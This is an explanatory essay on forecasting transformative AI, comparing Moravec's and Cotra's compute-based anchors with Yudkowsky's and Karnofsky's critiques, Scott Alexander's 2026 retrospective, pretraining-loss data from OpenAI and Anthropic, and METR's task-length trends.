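Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations, the first about Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec had used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second, and predicted from hardware trends that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. He expected strong AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

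Yudkowsky's explanation is that AI arrives when

compute available ≥ compute required, given what people know about building minds

Moravec forecast the available compute very well. He based his estimate of the required compute on the brain's speed, but that speed doesn't determine how much compute it takes to build a mind. The requirement also depends on how well the builders understand cognition. They could need little compute if they understand it well, and might need an enormous amount if they don't. Nobody knows how the requirement falls as knowledge grows.

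Yudkowsky also argues that operations in a brain and on a chip aren't interchangeable. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in a fraction of a second can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this with billions of neurons working at once. A chip can always imitate 1,000 simultaneous operations by doing them one after another, but 1,000 sequential steps often can't be done at once, because later steps need the results of earlier ones. Neurons are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes more synapses than transistors. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who knew enough could build a mind as capable as a person's with fewer operations per second than the brain makes good use of.

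That conclusion is about what is possible in principle. With current knowledge, developers have used hundreds of times the human lifetime compute estimate without matching people at most work. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed also allows for some of the differences between neurons and chips.

Cotra also partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. She tried six starting points for the compute requirement and let it fall as algorithms improved, whereas Moravec had used one fixed number. But all six may describe methods that nobody will use to build transformative AI, and that part of Yudkowsky's objection still stands.

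He did make one prediction about scale, which was that he suspected the exact GPT design, enlarged to Cotra's idea of human size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Nobody has trained that design at that size. Later language models far surpass GPT-4, but their design and training have changed in many ways, so the prediction was wrong only if he meant it to cover these modified models too.

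### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts much of this. He thinks developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI through the brute-force training that Cotra's report describes, and that a shortage of suitable data or environments could delay it until long after they can afford the compute. A breakthrough in algorithms could also bring it much sooner.

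He uses the anchors to set limits on reasonable opinion. If by some year developers can afford even the most expensive plausible way of training a transformative model, and have had decades to look for cheaper ways, it would be surprising if none had worked. Cotra's report contains the same argument.

On this basis, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He could sympathise with anyone who said 25% or 75% for 2060, but not with someone well outside that range.

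These limits depend on the anchors that require the most compute. Karnofsky expected developers to be able to train models ten times the size of a brain by 2060, on tasks where each attempt takes a huge amount of computation, and to repeat all the computation of evolution by 2100. The failure of training runs at 1e24 FLOP, or at Grok 4's 5e26, to produce transformative AI is no evidence against either claim.

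Yudkowsky replied that a compute-intensive method sets an upper limit only if it works. Anyone who treated 1e24 FLOP as enough, because a human brain uses about that much over a lifetime, would have set a limit that developers have now passed without producing transformative AI. Nobody has tested Cotra's higher anchors, although they have more support than the lifetime figure. Three extrapolate from the measured performance of neural networks, and another is based on evolution, which did produce human intelligence.

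Passing the lifetime figure is therefore only weak evidence for either side. It removes a little of the probability that Karnofsky gave to the early years. Yudkowsky had said that the brain's figure carries almost no information about machines, so he had no reason to expect either success or failure at 1e24 FLOP. The Claude models of 2026 are better evidence for his view that knowledge determines how much compute is needed, because some of them outperformed Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its compute.

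### Why the whole forecast now looks too late

Cotra's lowest anchor was too low as a point estimate, but her overall forecast now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 account put her median date at 2052, though she had moved to 2040 by that year. In February 2026, Scott Alexander wrote there that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible and that most informed guesses ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

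Alexander argues that the framework was sound but one growth rate, for algorithmic progress, was badly wrong. Largely because of that error, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Davidson's successor to Cotra's model gave a median of 2043, or 2030 when Crox reran it with Epoch AI's growth rates.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the dates are. Start with GPT-3's 3.1e23 FLOP in mid-2020 and let effective compute grow at a constant rate until it reaches a hypothesis's median:

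years needed = log(median ÷ 3.1e23) ÷ log(yearly growth)

| Hypothesis | Median (FLOP) | Year reached at 3.6× a year | Year reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after the discount | 1e28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 | 2047 | 2035 |
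| Evolution | 1e41 | 2052 | 2038 |

The faster rate moves the date from 2040 to 2031 under the medium-horizon hypothesis, to which Cotra gave the most weight. Her own median was later than 2040 partly because she didn't expect spending to keep growing at the same pace for decades.

The correction also makes the lifetime anchor look worse. Developers reached its discounted median in about 2025. At the growth rate Cotra expected, they would not have reached it until about 2029, and the absence of transformative AI today would be no surprise. Yet a forecaster who dropped this anchor in 2020 because it was too low, and changed nothing else, would have made a slightly later and probably worse forecast.

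#### Whether the framework held up

Alexander argues that the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. He also credits Cotra with predicting that progress would be smooth and measurable. He sees only two sharp bends in the history of AI, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, in the length of tasks models could do. He thinks neither is large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

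Alexander does give Yudkowsky credit for the date. Yudkowsky had reasoned that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then, so AI would come sooner either way. Alexander thinks deep learning itself succeeded early.

Critics of the retrospective reply that reasoning models were exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's models had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, but GPT-5 was a large improvement without a similar increase, which a forecast based on the size of training runs would have missed. Others answer that reasoning models brought a one-off gain, perhaps two years of progress, and that its cost limits how far developers can extend it.

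The critics also object to averaging the anchors. Rough estimates often work because small errors partly cancel. If five independent guesses are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of about five. But this doesn't help when one guess could be off by many orders of magnitude, as Cotra's allowance for inefficient algorithms could be. And the fact that two extreme anchors cancel out isn't reassuring if neither has much to do with how people will build AI.

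Alexander's evidence supports the framework's compute forecasts better than its anchors. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, though they left out the trend toward longer training runs. That is a real success for six-year forecasts. But the anchors, apart from the lowest, remain untested. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many people in the field now believe, and that agreement will be the only evidence for it until 2030.

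#### Overconfidence

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra's model for understating uncertainty, because it used a probability distribution for the compute required but fixed values for some of the growth rates. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, although he had two more years of data than she did.

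In the medium-horizon row of the table, the date is 2040 if algorithms improve 1.3× a year and 2032 if they improve 3× a year and everything else stays the same. The rate is uncertain, so a model that holds it fixed leaves out a possible eight-year shift in the date. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had nearly identified the same problem. He argued that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the weak basis for the estimated rate of algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist picked the wrong parameter but was right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses.

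Wider uncertainty about growth would have given more probability to early dates as well as late ones, so Hobbhahn's criticism is not a reason to expect nothing unusual for a long time, though doubts about a forecast are often taken that way.

### Training compute, loss and capability

Even a perfect forecast of effective compute is useful only if compute tracks what models can do. Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining loss data that make it possible to check an intermediate step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released its record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Kaplan responded twelve days later with Anthropic's. Pachocki also proposed that companies use loss to agree on limits to the pace of development.

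Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token)

Here n is the number of tokens and p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data and units, so a loss of 0.9 at one company can't be compared with 0.28 at the other.

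More pretraining compute normally lowers the pretraining loss, and so do better algorithms and data. But developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning begins. The next table compares the loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, using figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
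| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

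GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year before Claude Mythos. At that rate, the 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress, with almost no change in pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

Training compute would have been no better a guide. The reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably added less than 10% to the model's training compute, but the score rose by 15.5 points. Epoch AI notes that pretraining once accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and that pretraining compute was a reasonable proxy for capability at the time. Cotra wrote her report during that period.

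The gain in capability that accompanies a given drop in loss also varies within one company. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by nearly the same amount, 4.8 points, but the loss fell by 0.011, over five times as much.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much.

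Part of the flat stretch may not be real. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz warns that the figures may not be corrected for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so a better model can show the same loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test set, taken from its own code, is small.

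Pretraining still matters. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A developer with a better pretrained model can expect at least a certain level of skill, and reinforcement learning may add a great deal more. This fits how Karnofsky uses compute, as a guide to the latest date by which AI of a certain level should be possible.

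Kaplan considers total training compute a weaker guide than loss, because algorithms have improved so quickly. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its research. If so, the largest training runs could stop growing while models kept improving. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total research compute may therefore be a better basis for forecasts than its largest run.

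#### Loss as a new anchor

Pachocki also uses loss to forecast capabilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but unlike Cotra, he doesn't tie "transformative" to economic growth.

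The date again depends on the growth rate. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would get from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to that range in April or May 2027. At the pace before that, it would take until 2029 or 2030. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732, which makes the 2027 dates more likely.

Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. His objection to the brain's figure also applies here, because a smooth curve can show when a number will be reached without showing what a model will be able to do then. But Pachocki's range has an advantage over the lifetime anchor, since he can compare it with the abilities of more than a dozen models on the same curve.

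### Compute used when a model runs

A reasoning model can improve its answer by working longer. Training totals don't count the compute this takes, and loss doesn't reflect it. Pachocki says that a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss.

A model that uses 200 billion parameters on each token takes about 4e11 FLOP to write a token, at 2 FLOP per parameter. A 5,000-token answer takes 2e15 FLOP, about two seconds of a brain's computation by Carlsmith's estimate. A team of agents that writes a billion tokens while working on one mathematical problem uses 4e20 FLOP, which is about four and a half days of a brain's computation and less than a thousandth of the lifetime figure.

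Suppose, for illustration, that making a model's answers ten times longer improves its performance as much as training it with ten times the compute. Raising training compute from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP takes an extra 9e25 FLOP. Making a 5,000-token answer ten times longer takes an extra 1.8e16 FLOP, so longer answers add less compute in total until the model has answered five billion questions. A mathematician who needs one proof would choose the longer answer, while a company with a popular chatbot might prefer to use more compute for training.

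A forecast based on training compute can miss the first appearance of an ability by years. A company may be able to demonstrate the ability on a few expensive problems long before it can afford to offer it to everyone. But if a system can match an engineer only when running it costs more than the engineer's salary, it isn't yet transformative by Cotra's definition, so the forecast also needs to include the price of running models.

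Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it tested, apparently because of reasoning models. These models benefit from both reinforcement learning and longer answers, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Forecasting from task length

Forecasters can instead ignore compute and extrapolate from what models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR calls this length the 50% time horizon. Cotra's horizons are feedback delays, which are unrelated to this measure.

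METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For each model it then fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

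GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon is therefore an average over tasks that vary widely in how hard they are for a machine.

METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. After it enlarged its set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The next table extrapolates from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours.

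| Trend | GPT-5's horizon | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original long-run trend | 2 h 17 min | 7 months | March 2029 |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 2 h 17 min | 109 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024, enlarged set | 3 h 32 min | 89 days | December 2026 |

Changing the test questions alone brings the date forward by six months. METR can't check the earliest date because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive to create and require paying people to spend weeks on them.

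Task length has advantages over training compute. METR can measure a model without knowing how its developer trained it, and the result includes the benefits of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The trend in task length also reflects the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that time horizons began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, a change that the compute totals for GPT-4o and o1 would not have shown.

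A trend in the length of tasks that models can complete doesn't explain why they improve, so it gives no warning of when improvement might stop. Companies plan data centres and power supplies years ahead, so forecasters can estimate future compute before anyone trains the models. If chips or money ran short, a compute forecast would show slower growth, but an extrapolation of task length wouldn't change until new models were tested.

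*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on which of two chatbots people prefer, and then use it to predict the score. Release dates are public, but outsiders can now only guess the training compute of most leading models.

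METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with full instructions and a clear test of success. METR compares models with people new to the project, such as freelancers, who take longer than colleagues who already know it. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

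Like the anchors, task length gives a forecast of transformative AI only when someone chooses a threshold. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once it handled tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. Going from two weeks to three months takes about eight months if task length doubles every 89 days, and about a year and a half if it doubles every seven months. Disagreement about this threshold therefore moves the date much less than disagreement about the compute required, where Cotra's medians differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. However, the guess applies to real projects, and Alexander warns that the same ability might correspond to a very different length on METR's scale.
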